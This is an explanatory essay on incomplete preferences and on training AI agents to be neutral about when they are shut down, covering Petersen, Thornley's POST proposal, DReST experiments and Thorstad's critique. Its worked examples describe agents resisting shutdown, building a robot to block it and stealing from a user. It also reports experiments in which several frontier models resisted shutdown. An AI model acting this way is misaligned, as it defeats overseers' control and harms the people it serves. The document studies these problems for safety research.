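In a version with the two holidays, a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes gets the safari tickets and which gets the scuba tickets. Another coin toss puts $50 in the left box. You know the money is on the left, but not which holiday is. The left box offers the same chance of each holiday as the right one, plus $50, so it seems that you should take it. But once you knew where the tickets were, you would have no preference between the boxes, because adding $50 to one holiday doesn't make you prefer it to the other.

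Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, which permits a choice if that choice has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of completing the agent's preferences. The left box is better by $50 on every completion, so prospectism requires you to take it.

Bales and colleagues reject prospectism because it conflicts with a principle they call Competitiveness. Under this principle, a choice is permissible if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than any alternative's, provided that the choice doesn't affect which state holds. Taking the right box is therefore permissible.

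In the pizza game, Competitiveness also permits refusing both trades. If the pizza starts as mushroom, refusing leaves the agent with mushroom instead of anchovy, which is no worse by its preferences. If it starts as anchovy, refusing leaves the agent with anchovy instead of pepperoni, which is also no worse. An agent that judged plans only by Competitiveness would therefore have no strict reason to commit to accepting both trades.

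Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle plausible, under which an agent must choose an option that passes this test if others fail it. Suppose Kay can have the seven-day holiday for certain, or let a coin decide between the six-day holiday and the course. The stronger principle requires her to take the seven-day holiday, because it is no worse than the course and better than the six-day holiday, which the coin toss might give her. The unanimity rule permits either choice, since the coin toss is worth 4.5 on her painting scale and the seven-day holiday only 1. So comparing outcomes state by state can be stricter than the unanimity rule as well as more lenient.

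The unanimity rule has its own difficulty when it compares gambles by expected value. Suppose a week of pottery with her children is worth 3 to Kay on each scale. An even chance of the seven-day holiday or the course is worth 4.5 on each, so by unanimity she strictly prefers the gamble. Yet she prefers neither the holiday nor the course to the pottery week. Harvey Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that forbids such preferences. It says that an agent may prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman proves that if an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, this axiom is incompatible with Independence, a standard axiom that the unanimity rule satisfies when it compares gambles by expected value.

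The preference for accepting both trades is consistent with Negative Dominance, because the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom. It also doesn't depend on the exact utilities, since accepting both replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy the same. Only a state-by-state comparison of outcomes could count against it.

The case for accepting both trades is stronger if the game is repeated. Suppose the agent plays 1,000 times and adds up its scores. Accepting every trade gives it a higher total on both scales as long as the pizza starts as mushroom between 334 and 666 times, which is almost certain. A defender of Competitiveness could then agree that the agent should accept every trade. The dispute is still open for a single game. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, develops a new theory of choice for agents with incomplete preferences in response to a similar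 puzzle, and asks whether the puzzle shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

### Do the gaps survive?

An agent might avoid dominated plans only by losing its preferential gaps. The gradual loss of these gaps in an agent's behaviour, as it makes repeated choices, is called trammelling. In a section written with Eric Chen, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that Dynamic Strong Maximality does not cause trammelling if the agent knows the structure of its decision tree, including where chance plays a part. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. An observer can then tell where the mule will end up, but cannot conclude that it preferred hay, because going to the water was equally permissible when it set off.

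In the discussion below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks one of its permissible plans and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. The pizza game gives him some support. Suppose an agent with complete preferences ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of David's and John's scales, with weights that add up to 1. It would accept only the pepperoni trade if David's weight were below one third, both trades if it were between one third and two thirds, and only the anchovy trade if it were above two thirds. So each undominated plan is one that some agent with complete preferences would follow.

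Petersen replied that he uses "trammelling" to mean that repeated choice shrinks the set of permissible options. Picking B from a set containing A, A+ and B does not make an agent prefer B to A+, because it might pick A+ if it faced the same set again. This shows that a single choice does not reveal a preference. But Wentworth was describing what the agent does after it has picked, and the reply does not refute that description.

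Petersen also claimed in this exchange that the agent doesn't care whether it gets one permissible option, another, or an even chance of either. Under the unanimity rule, this is false in the pizza game. An even chance of the anchovy-only plan and the pepperoni-only plan is worth 2.25 on one scale and 1.75 on the other, which is worse on both than the third permissible plan, accepting both trades. The claim would be true if the agent's preferences were complete, since all its permissible options would then have the same expected utility.

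Some trammelling does occur when the agent meets options it had not foreseen. Suppose Kay gives up the seven-day holiday for the course, thinking this is her last choice, and someone then offers her the six-day holiday in exchange. Petersen extends his rule so that an agent never picks an option worse than one it knew it could have had earlier. Kay must therefore keep the course. She has no preference between the course and the six-day holiday, but she now behaves as if she preferred the course.

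Petersen proves three limits on this effect, for trees without chance events:

- If the tree grows but brings no new options, the agent remains as free as before to choose among the options that were acceptable at the start.
- If new options appear and preferences are transitive, the agent remains free to choose among any available options that it cannot compare with one another, provided it strictly prefers nothing else to any of them.
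- Suppose the options also divide into classes, such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class and no two from different classes. Then there are at least as many options among which it remains free to choose as there are classes.

If Kay could compare any two beach holidays and any two painting courses, but no holiday with any course, her options would form two classes. She would always be free to choose between the best holiday and the best course. Her gap between the six-day holiday and the course might still disappear in practice, as it did when she had to turn that holiday down.

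The assumption about classes is demanding, and the full pizza menu violates it. The agent can compare cheese with either mushroom or anchovy, because both scales rank cheese last, but it cannot compare mushroom with anchovy. Both scales rank sausage first, so the agent takes sausage if it is available. The limits then guarantee nothing about its gap between mushroom and anchovy. Petersen accepts that some gaps may close, and thinks the question in each case is whether the ones that matter will survive.

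## Whose preference has to favour the commitment

David and John gain from a contract in the pizza game, but a single agent with the same incomplete preferences may have no use for one. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen pointed out that building a group agent out of several subagents is different from building a single agent with incomplete preferences. Wentworth suggested that if the subagents would trade with each other so as to behave more like an agent with complete preferences, then a single agent with the same incomplete preferences would precommit to behave that way. He said that he had never worked through the mathematics, and that he used subagents because they made the subject easier to think about.

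Petersen thought his results ruled this out. He asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself, and not its negotiating subagents, strictly prefers to what it would otherwise have done.

### Can a single agent trade with itself?

Another participant replied that the agent doesn't need literal subagents. It can notice that its preferences "factorize", meaning they divide into several complete rankings. It can then trade these rankings off against each other and acquire more resources, without doing worse by any of them.

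The commenter's example is the single-sweetening money pump, in which an agent can swap A for B and then B for A+. In Kay's version, A is the six-day holiday, B is the painting course and A+ is the seven-day holiday. According to the commenter, an agent that foresees both swaps and still keeps A follows a dominated plan.

Petersen answered that his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, lets the agent end up with either A+ or B. Neither outcome is dominated or compulsory, so the agent has no reason to make one more likely at the expense of the other. The commenter replied that the first swap is still forced. The agent reliably gives up A for B, although it has no preference between them.

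The commenter is right that the agent will move across a gap in its preferences when this leads to something better. That matters to a designer who hoped the gap would stop the agent from moving between two kinds of outcome. But the agent makes the first swap without binding itself, because swapping is already part of any plan it finds acceptable, so this isn't an example of the commitment Petersen asked for.

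A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* tried to construct such a commitment by adding an earlier choice, at which the agent can pay to fill the gap in its preferences. Suppose Kay would toss a fair coin at each of her two choices. She would get the six-day holiday half the time, and the course and the seven-day holiday a quarter of the time each. If she binds herself always to make the first swap, and to make the second three times in four, she still gets the course a quarter of the time but gets the seven-day holiday the rest of the time, so she should be willing to pay to bind herself.

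The commenter later withdrew the argument after realising that an agent planning ahead as Thornley proposes would not keep the six-day holiday in the first place. Thornley had already said that his rule has the same effect as the proposed commitment, because it moves probability from the worse outcome to the better one.

### What a subagent might be

"Subagent" can mean a real part of a system with its own power to act, such as a trader in a market or a program that can veto a decision. If a contract benefits every part, each has a reason to sign it. If the parts can also agree on the contract and enforce it, the whole system is then committed, even if it has no preferences beyond theirs. Petersen accepts that collusion between subagents looks like the main initial obstacle to building an agent with preferential gaps from such parts.

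A subagent can also be one of the utility functions used to describe a single agent. These functions represent what the agent cares about, so if a commitment scores higher than the agent's baseline on all of them, the agent has a reason to make it, even though the functions can't agree to it themselves.

The number of functions depends on the representation. The theorem that Petersen uses requires every complete ranking that is consistent with the agent's preferences. For Kay's three options, there are five:

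- The seven-day holiday, then the six-day one, then the course.
- The seven-day holiday, then the six-day one and the course equally.
- The seven-day holiday, then the course, then the six-day holiday.
- The seven-day holiday and the course equally, then the six-day holiday.
- The course, then the seven-day holiday, then the six-day one.

Wentworth considers the full set unnecessary because fewer rankings can reproduce the same preferences. The first and last rankings on the list are enough here. A vote between the seven-day holiday and the course would be tied if only those two rankings counted, but the holiday would win by three votes to one, with one abstention, if all five did. Kay's preferences are the same in both cases, so she can't use such a vote to decide what to commit to.

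Finally, subagents may just be a summary of how an agent has behaved. An agent that never swaps mushroom for anchovy, or anchovy for pepperoni, behaves as David and John do with their vetoes. But it may refuse these swaps because it lacks information or time to think, and it may refuse the contract for the same reason. The agent doesn't have a reason to commit just because committing scores better on functions that an observer has fitted to its past choices.

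Wentworth told Petersen that he had been thinking about revealed preferences, the ones an observer would infer from an agent's choices. Petersen replied that choices rarely determine preferences. When the outcome is uncertain, for example, a choice also depends on the agent's beliefs, so an observer can't infer the agent's preferences from the choice alone.

He gave another commenter an example of how an inferred ranking can fail. An agent that prefers A+ to A, and cannot compare either with B, will choose A+ or B when offered all three. An observer could infer that the agent is indifferent between A+ and B. If B+, an improved version of B, is then added, that inference implies that the agent will always choose B+ over A+, but in fact it may choose either.

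### When the subagents' gain is the agent's gain

Wentworth left the mathematics undone, but it is short for a single agent with two utility functions. Suppose the agent compares gambles by applying the unanimity rule to their expected utilities. Each plan then has two scores, written here with David's first.

1. David and John have a contract to sign if some available plan raises at least one score above the baseline and lowers neither.
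2. Under the unanimity rule, the agent strictly prefers a plan to its baseline in exactly the same circumstances.
3. So from any given baseline, the subagents can improve their position by contract if and only if the agent can make a commitment that it strictly prefers.

Wentworth's translation is therefore correct if the baseline stays the same, but his subagents and Petersen's agent start from different baselines. With both vetoes in place, David and John start from (2, 1.5), and the full contract takes them to (2.5, 2). A single agent that plans to accept only the anchovy trade starts from (3, 1). Signing the contract would raise one of its scores and lower the other. Committing to any lottery over plans would do the same, unless it left both scores unchanged or lowered both.

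Step 2 assumes that the unanimity rule is the right way to compare gambles. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, contrast two conflicting principles for comparing them. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first gives the same probabilities, but of outcomes the agent prefers. It favours the contract over the vetoes. Under Statewise Maximality, an agent need not disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to result in an outcome the agent disprefers. Like Competitiveness, this principle allows the agent to keep the vetoes.

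If David and John are real people, the case for the contract doesn't depend on this dispute. Each has complete preferences and expects to gain 0.5, so each has an ordinary reason to sign. In this respect, the case is stronger for a committee than for a single agent with the same preferences.

A single agent that has no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences may also have no reason to keep them, as Thornley acknowledged in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. Omohundro's argument gives an agent a reason to resist having a preference reversed. But if the agent has no preference between x and y, acquiring a preference for x would only lead it to choose x, and it doesn't now prefer y. Thornley mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that filling a gap will often lead to other choices that look bad by the agent's current preferences, but says that a short version of it did not convince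 him. Williamson's argument has little force if the agent fills its gaps by maximising a weighted sum of its utility functions, with positive weight on each, because such an agent never picks a dominated plan.

### What happens if there is no deal

To judge a contract, David and John need to know what each will get without it. Bargaining theorists call this the fallback or disagreement point. In the pizza game, the veto rule determines the fallback. David and John's preferences alone would not be enough to determine it.

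Petersen made a similar point when a reader asked him where Wentworth and Lorell's argument fails, saying that their rule treats one option as the default. His own rule has no default, so an agent that starts with B in the commenter's example may choose either A+ or B if both are available. The commenter described a different rule, under which the agent's starting point breaks the tie. Of two agents with the same preferences, one that starts with A makes both swaps and gets A+, while one that starts with B keeps B.

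The table shows how the fallback affects the bargain in the single-offer game, where the pizza is equally likely to start as mushroom or anchovy.

| If David and John do not agree | David expects | John expects | David's gain from the full contract | John's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps his veto | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A fair coin selects one of them to decide | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
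| A lottery selects David four times in five | 2.7 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| David always decides | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the third case, David would refuse the full contract but could accept a milder one. If David and John always accept the anchovy trade and accept the pepperoni trade with probability q, David expects 3 − q/2 and John expects 1 + q. Both gain if q is between 0.3 and 0.6. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives q = 0.45. In the last case, David has nothing to gain from any contract.

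### The weights that a completion brings in

Even a bargain that leaves both better off does more than remove a gap. A theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 makes this precise. Suppose that a group and each of its members maximise expected utility using the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also follows the unanimity rule, the weights can all be positive.

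The theorem holds because the group's indifference makes its utility for a gamble depend only on the members' expected utilities. A lottery between two gambles averages the members' expected utilities and the group's in the same proportions, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

Suppose David's utility has weight w and John's has weight 1 − w. Mushroom is then worth 2 − w, anchovy 1 + 2w and pepperoni 3 − w. Under the full contract, pepperoni ranks first and mushroom last of the three. This requires w to be between one third and two thirds, so a unit of David's utility must count for more than half a unit of John's but less than two. If David gives up his veto only with some probability, as in the randomised contract, an expected-utility maximiser will consider that arrangement best only if it is indifferent about David's trade. For that,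 w must be exactly two thirds, which means one unit for David counts for two of John's.

The incomplete preferences do not supply this exchange rate. If all of David's utilities were ten times as large, he would still rank every pizza and gamble the same way, and the unanimity rule would give the same verdicts. But an agent that adds the two scales with equal weights would accept both trades with the original numbers and only the anchovy trade with the larger ones. An agent that weights its utility functions equally is therefore still choosing an exchange rate, because the result depends on the units.

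A completion can also make a commitment look better than it did when the agent made it. Suppose the agent that planned to accept only the anchovy trade adopts equal weights on the original scales. Its old plan now scores 2 and accepting both trades scores 2.25, so it is glad to have changed. But the test for a commitment uses the preferences the agent had before committing, which did not favour either plan.

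### Why real subagents may fail to agree

*Why Not Subagents?* leaves the choice among possible completions to bargaining, and acknowledges that the subagents could end up with a dominated result if bargaining breaks down. A commenter on the post thought this could happen for the same reasons that trade between rational agents is sometimes inefficient, and cited Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem. It concerns a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them, when either might value it more. Without an outside subsidy, no bargaining procedure that both would join voluntarily can ensure that the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

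For example, suppose John wants to buy David's veto on the pepperoni trade. Each knows what the veto is worth to himself but not what it is worth to the other. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the veto is worth more to John half the time. But David has a reason to overstate his value, and John has a reason to understate his. Under the best possible procedure, David sells only if the veto is worth at least 0.25 more to John than to him, which happens 28 per cent of the time. Together they get 84 per cent of the gains they could get if each knew the other's value.

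The commenter considered whether a computerised contract could solve the problem by disclosing private information only under agreed conditions, but expected such contracts to be expensive. An ordinary contract may also cost too much, especially when the gains are as small as in the pizza game with three offers.

Another commenter asked whether the subagents might have preferences about the bargaining itself, such as how they randomise. In the game where mushroom is the starting pizza a quarter of the time, a lottery over David's veto gains each of them 0.25. If David loses 0.3 because he dislikes leaving the matter to chance, he will refuse, because the agreement would leave him worse off overall despite giving them a better distribution of pizzas.

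Another case in the comments has much higher stakes. Two people are slowly dying on a desert island, and a boat may arrive that can save only one of them. The commenter who proposed it thought that neither would agree to the other's rescue, and that one would probably kill the other. Another participant objected that the two have incompatible aims, and that their joint preferences are not incomplete in the way Wentworth and Lorell's argument requires.

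Whether the two people can agree on a lottery depends on what would happen without one and how each rates their chances. If the boat would otherwise leave without either of them, a fair lottery raises each person's chance of rescue from zero to one half. But if they would otherwise fight, and each is 60 per cent confident of winning, no lottery can satisfy both, because each would need at least a 60 per cent chance and the two chances cannot add up to 120 per cent. Any lottery they agree on must also bind the loser after the draw.

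Hidden information and fights over a boat do not arise among a single agent's utility functions. Committing may still have downsides for the agent, or the agent may care about how it makes a decision, but its own test for a commitment already includes both.

### Designers decide where one agent ends

*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) argues that people who build AI systems have to choose where one agent ends and another begins. Self-driving cars of the same make may share software updates and driving data, so in many ways they form a single system. But an owner may expect her car to put her safety first and keep her location private. The boundary can also depend on the purpose. For example, the cars could share all their data but make selfish decisions, or share very little but make altruistic ones.

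Where a designer draws the boundary affects whether the parts have to bargain and what can go wrong if they do. If two cars that act for different owners share no data, each may have private information, as the buyer and seller do in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Sharing data removes that obstacle, but the owners' interests may still conflict.

Conitzer describes two cars of the same make that meet on the road in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where driving defensively means cooperating. If the cars were separate agents that reason causally, they would need a commitment in order to cooperate. A single agent that controlled both cars and cared about both owners could have them drive defensively without one. A designer who writes the program for both cars could also make them drive defensively, because, as Conitzer notes, the designer already has a strong form of commitment power.

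Designers can also merge several people's objectives into one before a system runs. For a system that allocates medical treatment, Conitzer suggests asking people for relative judgements, for example that saving 100 patients of one type is as valuable as saving 103 of another. It is unclear what units people could use to value saving a single patient, just as it is unclear how to compare one person's utility with another's. The designers then need a rule for combining the answers, which determines how much each person's judgement counts. An agent built this way can have complete preferences from the start. It never had to prefer completing them, because its designers had already decided to do so.

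## An agent trained to be neutral about when it is shut down

Designers can also leave gaps in an agent's preferences on purpose. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) develops Elliott Thornley's contest entry, which prompted the pizza argument, into a full proposal. It recommends training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is roughly the whole life of an agent, and its length is the number of steps before the agent receives a signal to shut down. A POST-agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it might prefer making five paperclips in ten steps to making four in ten steps, but have no preference between either of those and making a million in eleven steps.

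A large enough improvement to the beach holiday would make Kay prefer it to the painting course, but no improvement to a trajectory would make the POST-agent prefer it to one of a different length. An agent with complete preferences could be neutral about when it is shut down only if it valued a short and a long trajectory exactly equally, and adding one paperclip to either would end that neutrality.

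Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, in case designers fail both to make an agent do what people want and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. He expects POST to be easier to train because it doesn't depend on complicated facts about human preferences.

### Choosing at random or keeping what one has

Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. He treats these as technical definitions, not as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "preference". Under David and John's vetoes, by contrast, the pair keep the pizza they have whenever they lack a preference. Thornley objects to such rules because some sets of options have no obvious status quo.

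The uncommitted baseline depends on which definition is used. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips starts with a short trajectory containing one paperclip. It can swap this for a long trajectory containing two paperclips, and then swap that for a short trajectory containing two.

| What the agent does when it lacks a preference | Uncommitted baseline | Most it could gain by committing |
|---|---|---|
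| Keeps what it has | Short with one paperclip | 1 paperclip |
| Tosses a fair coin at each choice | Short with one (1/2), long with two (1/4), short with two (1/4) | 2/3 of a paperclip if its life is short, nothing if it is long |
| Plans ahead and picks at random among acceptable plans | Long with two, or short with two | Nothing |

The coin-tossing agent averages 4/3 paperclips when its life is short. If it committed to making the first swap, it would get two in every short life. An agent that chooses at random therefore still has a reason to commit unless it also plans ahead.

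### From lack of preference to neutrality

An agent that chooses at random between short and long trajectories might seem likely to resist shutdown at random too. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never faces such a clean choice. Whatever it does, it gives every length at least a tiny probability, because if it gave a length no probability at all, conditionalisation could never raise that figure, whatever evidence came in. He calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give some probability to all the same lengths, even if one makes early shutdown 99 per cent likely and the other 1 per cent. His argument then has three steps:

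1. A POST-agent has no preference between lotteries that are not same-length. Thornley derives this from POST and three further conditions, one of which is Lederman's Negative Dominance.
2. A competent agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes will not pay to make one of them likelier. If a spinning wheel decides the flavour of your free ice cream and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.
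3. Changing the chance of shutdown at a given moment moves probability from one length to another, so the agent will not pay to do it.

Thornley calls the result Neutrality. An agent choosing between two same-length lotteries always chooses the first if it prefers the first given some length and likes it at least as much as the second given every other length.

In his main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips knows that people want to shut it down. If it lets them, it makes one paperclip at the first step. Resisting uses up the resources for that paperclip but makes a second step much more likely. If there is a second step, the agent makes two paperclips then, whether or not it resisted.

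| Option | Total if shutdown comes after step 1 | Total if shutdown comes after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time before shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown.

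The result depends on resistance taking resources away from the agent's other goals. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because an agent can't use the same time, energy and computing power both to resist shutdown and to make paperclips. One exception is an agent that happens to build its factory on top of the only shutdown button. Having several independent ways to shut the agent down would guard against this.

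Neutrality does not settle a choice in which one option is better at one length and worse at another. For these cases Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+:

score of an option = the sum, over all possible lengths, of its expected utility given that length

The rule doesn't depend on how likely each length is. The agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes, although its actual beliefs may be accurate. It can still choose to invest. Suppose it can earn $1 at the first step, or nothing then and $3 at the second step if it is still running. Taking the dollar earns $1 at either length, for a score of 1 + 1 = 2. Investing earns nothing at the shorter length and $3 at the longer one, for a score of 0 + 3 = 3. The agent can add utilities at different lengths only if they are on a common scale, which Thornley proposes to set in training.

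Neutrality+ gives weaker protection against resistance when surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose this evidence would lead the agent to expect ten paperclips at the second step instead of two. Resisting then scores 0 + 10, against 1 + 3 for allowing shutdown, so the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving after almost no effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a token effort that scores 11 and raises its chance of survival only from 10 to 10.01 per cent.

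### Would the agent complete its preferences?

An agent with incomplete preferences might notice that money pumps could exploit it and complete its preferences as a precaution, a worry Thornley traces to Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He replies that the agent can avoid the pumps by making a plan and keeping to it, without completing its preferences. It doesn't matter to him whether keeping to the plan is rational, since designers only need an agent that does it. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales rejects the broader argument that advanced AI must act as if it maximises expected utility because it would otherwise be open to exploitation.

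Wentworth and Lorell's argument needs a separate answer because their subagents sign a contract to gain something, not to escape a money pump. In deployment, however, the neutral agent has few gaps in its preferences left to fill. Under Neutrality+, it ranks all same-length lotteries, and on Thornley's account a competent agent will face no others. To become an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, it would have to replace one complete ranking of the options it actually faces with another.

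Becoming a maximiser can leave the neutral agent worse off by its own lights. Suppose that just before the paperclip choice, someone offers to rewrite the agent, free of charge, to maximise expected paperclips. The rewritten agent would resist shutdown. It would make 0 paperclips instead of 1 if its life was short, and 2 instead of 3 if it was long, so the neutral agent strictly prefers to stay as it is. Omohundro pointed out that agents protect their present goals, and here that behaviour helps the designers.

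Other commitments fare differently under the same test:

- If a commitment costs something and only moves probability between lengths, the agent strictly prefers not to make it.
- If it is free and only moves probability between lengths, its value is exactly zero.
- If it makes the agent better off at some length and no worse off at any other, the agent strictly prefers to make it.

The shutdown version of the pizza contract raised profits without changing the overall chance of shutdown, so a neutral agent would sign it if signing were free. Planning ahead doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent gains by deciding in which circumstances it will be shut down.

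### Committing before the news arrives

Thornley works through a case of this kind, adapted from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who called the problem "managing the news". An agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps. A coin toss then brings good or bad news. After bad news, the agent will certainly reach a third step but earn nothing there. After good news, there is an 80 per cent chance that people shut it down before the third step, and if they don't, it earns $3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown after good news, cutting the chance of shutdown from 80 per cent to 20.

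In the last row of the table, the agent makes a different commitment, to shut itself down before the third step whenever the news is bad.

| What the agent does before the toss | Chance of a third step | Expected total without a third step | Expected total with a third step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | $2 | $2.50 | 4.50 |
| Builds the robot for free | 90% | $2 | $3.33 | 5.33 |
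| Builds the robot for $1 | 90% | $1 | $2.33 | 3.33 |
| Binds itself to shut down after bad news | 10% | $2 | $5 | 7.00 |

The agent builds the free robot because it leaves the agent no worse off at either length of life and better off at one, since more of its long lives now follow good news. The robot also cuts the chance of early shutdown from 40 to 10 per cent. A commitment of this kind can therefore undo the effect of neutrality, even though the agent never cared about living longer for its own sake.

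The agent has to act before the toss. After good news, resisting would leave it worse off at each length, so it would let people shut it down. As with the CVaR learner, its judgment of one branch depends on what happens in the other. Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents violate Independence, one of the axioms of expected utility, and that this might give them a reason to modify their own preferences. He gives three replies.

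Commitments use resources. On the figures above, the robot is worth building only if it costs less than about 42 cents, so at $1 it is no longer worthwhile. Designers can try to keep such commitments expensive.

The agent also will not pay extra to hide what it is doing. Suppose it can build the robot secretly for $1, or openly for 50 cents with a 99 per cent chance that people notice and shut the agent down at once. The neutral agent ignores that chance and builds the robot openly because that is cheaper.

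Thornley expects that an agent able to commit cheaply would mostly bind itself to shut down after all but the very best news. The last row of the table supports this. After that commitment, every life with a third step is worth $5, and the robot adds nothing. Such an agent is no threat, but it would be a poor worker because it would shut itself down after most ordinary news. Committing therefore has to be costly enough to protect the agent's usefulness as well as people's control over it.

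### Teaching an agent to choose at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that always take the same action in the same situation, because if an agent can always tell what situation it is in, some policy without randomness is at least as good as any other. Thornley and his colleagues avoid this with a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). It gives the agent less reward for choosing a trajectory length it has chosen before, and the agent can't remember its earlier choices.

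A simplified case shows why this works. An agent plays two games, choosing a short or a long one each time. It earns 1 from each game, but only 1/2 from the second if both are the same length. Always choosing the same length earns 1.5. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent, like the absent-minded driver, forgets whether it has already played. The best it can do is toss a fair coin each time, which earns 1.75 on average.

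*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reports the first tests, which placed simple agents in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square. The boards contained coins to collect and a button that delayed shutdown. These agents learned from a table of situations, so the experiment could show that the reward function worked but not that what the agents learned would carry over to new boards.

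Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this with neural networks. They scored agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of game length. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90 to 10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of those obtainable in a game of that length.

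An earlier online summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports how agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, did on boards they had not seen in training. The PPO agents scored 0.74 for usefulness and 0.75 for neutrality, and the A2C agents scored 0.74 and 0.77. Their usefulness was 11 and 18 per cent higher, respectively, than that of agents trained with an ordinary reward. The results carry over to unfamiliar boards, but the agents are some way from choosing evenly, since an agent would get a neutrality score of 0.75 by choosing one of two lengths about 79 per cent of the time.

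The language-model results at first looked much better. After fine-tuning with DReST, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both scored 1.00 on both measures on new tasks. On 7 October 2026, however, an update to the summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that the order of the options had partly caused some of these results. A model that responds to an option's position is not choosing at random between lengths. The researchers repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b, randomising the order of the options and letting the models reason before answering. They report that the trained models are still useful and neutral in unfamiliar contexts. The updated gain in usefulness for the A2C agents is 17 per cent.

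The experiment closest to the paperclip example gave language models the chance to pay to influence when shutdown occurred. In a version of the paper that predates the correction, DReST training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama. A fully neutral agent would never pay. Even if the order of the options had no effect on these figures, training only weakened the tendency to pay, while Thornley's argument requires a firm refusal.

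### What neutrality gives up

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality makes agents perform badly. Suppose a game offers one coin, but pressing a button extends it and makes 100 coins available. An ordinary learner presses the button and collects 100. An agent trained to choose each game length equally often presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Both get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because each collects every coin it could in the time it has. The loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more coins. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

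He compares the agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and either way would rather have kept his money. This reasoning ignores that paying keeps him out of jail. Thornley anticipates the comparison with a similar case, in which a car owner is deciding whether to pay a racketeer to protect his windscreen. The same reasoning fails for the car owner because he would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep his money and have a broken one. The POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life.

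This answers the charge that the agent is confused about its own interests, but the people who wanted the coins still go without them. They might lose even more in deployment, because the agent would never press the button if doing so had any downside for the agent and no benefit at any given length.

Thornley himself gives an example in which neutrality is reckless. An agent working for a user can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it will earn another $100. It has a 99 per cent chance of still running then if it works honestly, but only a 1 per cent chance if it steals. Honest work is worth $100 to the user on average and theft $3, but the neutral agent steals, because theft pays $1 more whether or not the agent is still running at the next step. Thornley replies that such an agent will at least let people shut it down, so they can retrain it to care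 about not stealing and do the same for each new fault they find. This reply works best for mistakes that do no serious harm before people discover them.

Other proposals have different drawbacks. In schemes by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman, the agent acts as if it were certain that shutdown will never come. Thornley points out that such an agent has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working, and will put resources into preparing for a future it is unlikely to have. He also doubts that designers could safely give an agent a false belief that shutdown is impossible, because the agent might discover the truth or distort its other beliefs to fit the false one.

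Thorstad questions whether the problem is serious enough to justify the loss of performance. He examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that low-stakes experiments like this provide little evidence about whether an agent would resist shutdown when its actions threatened a catastrophe.

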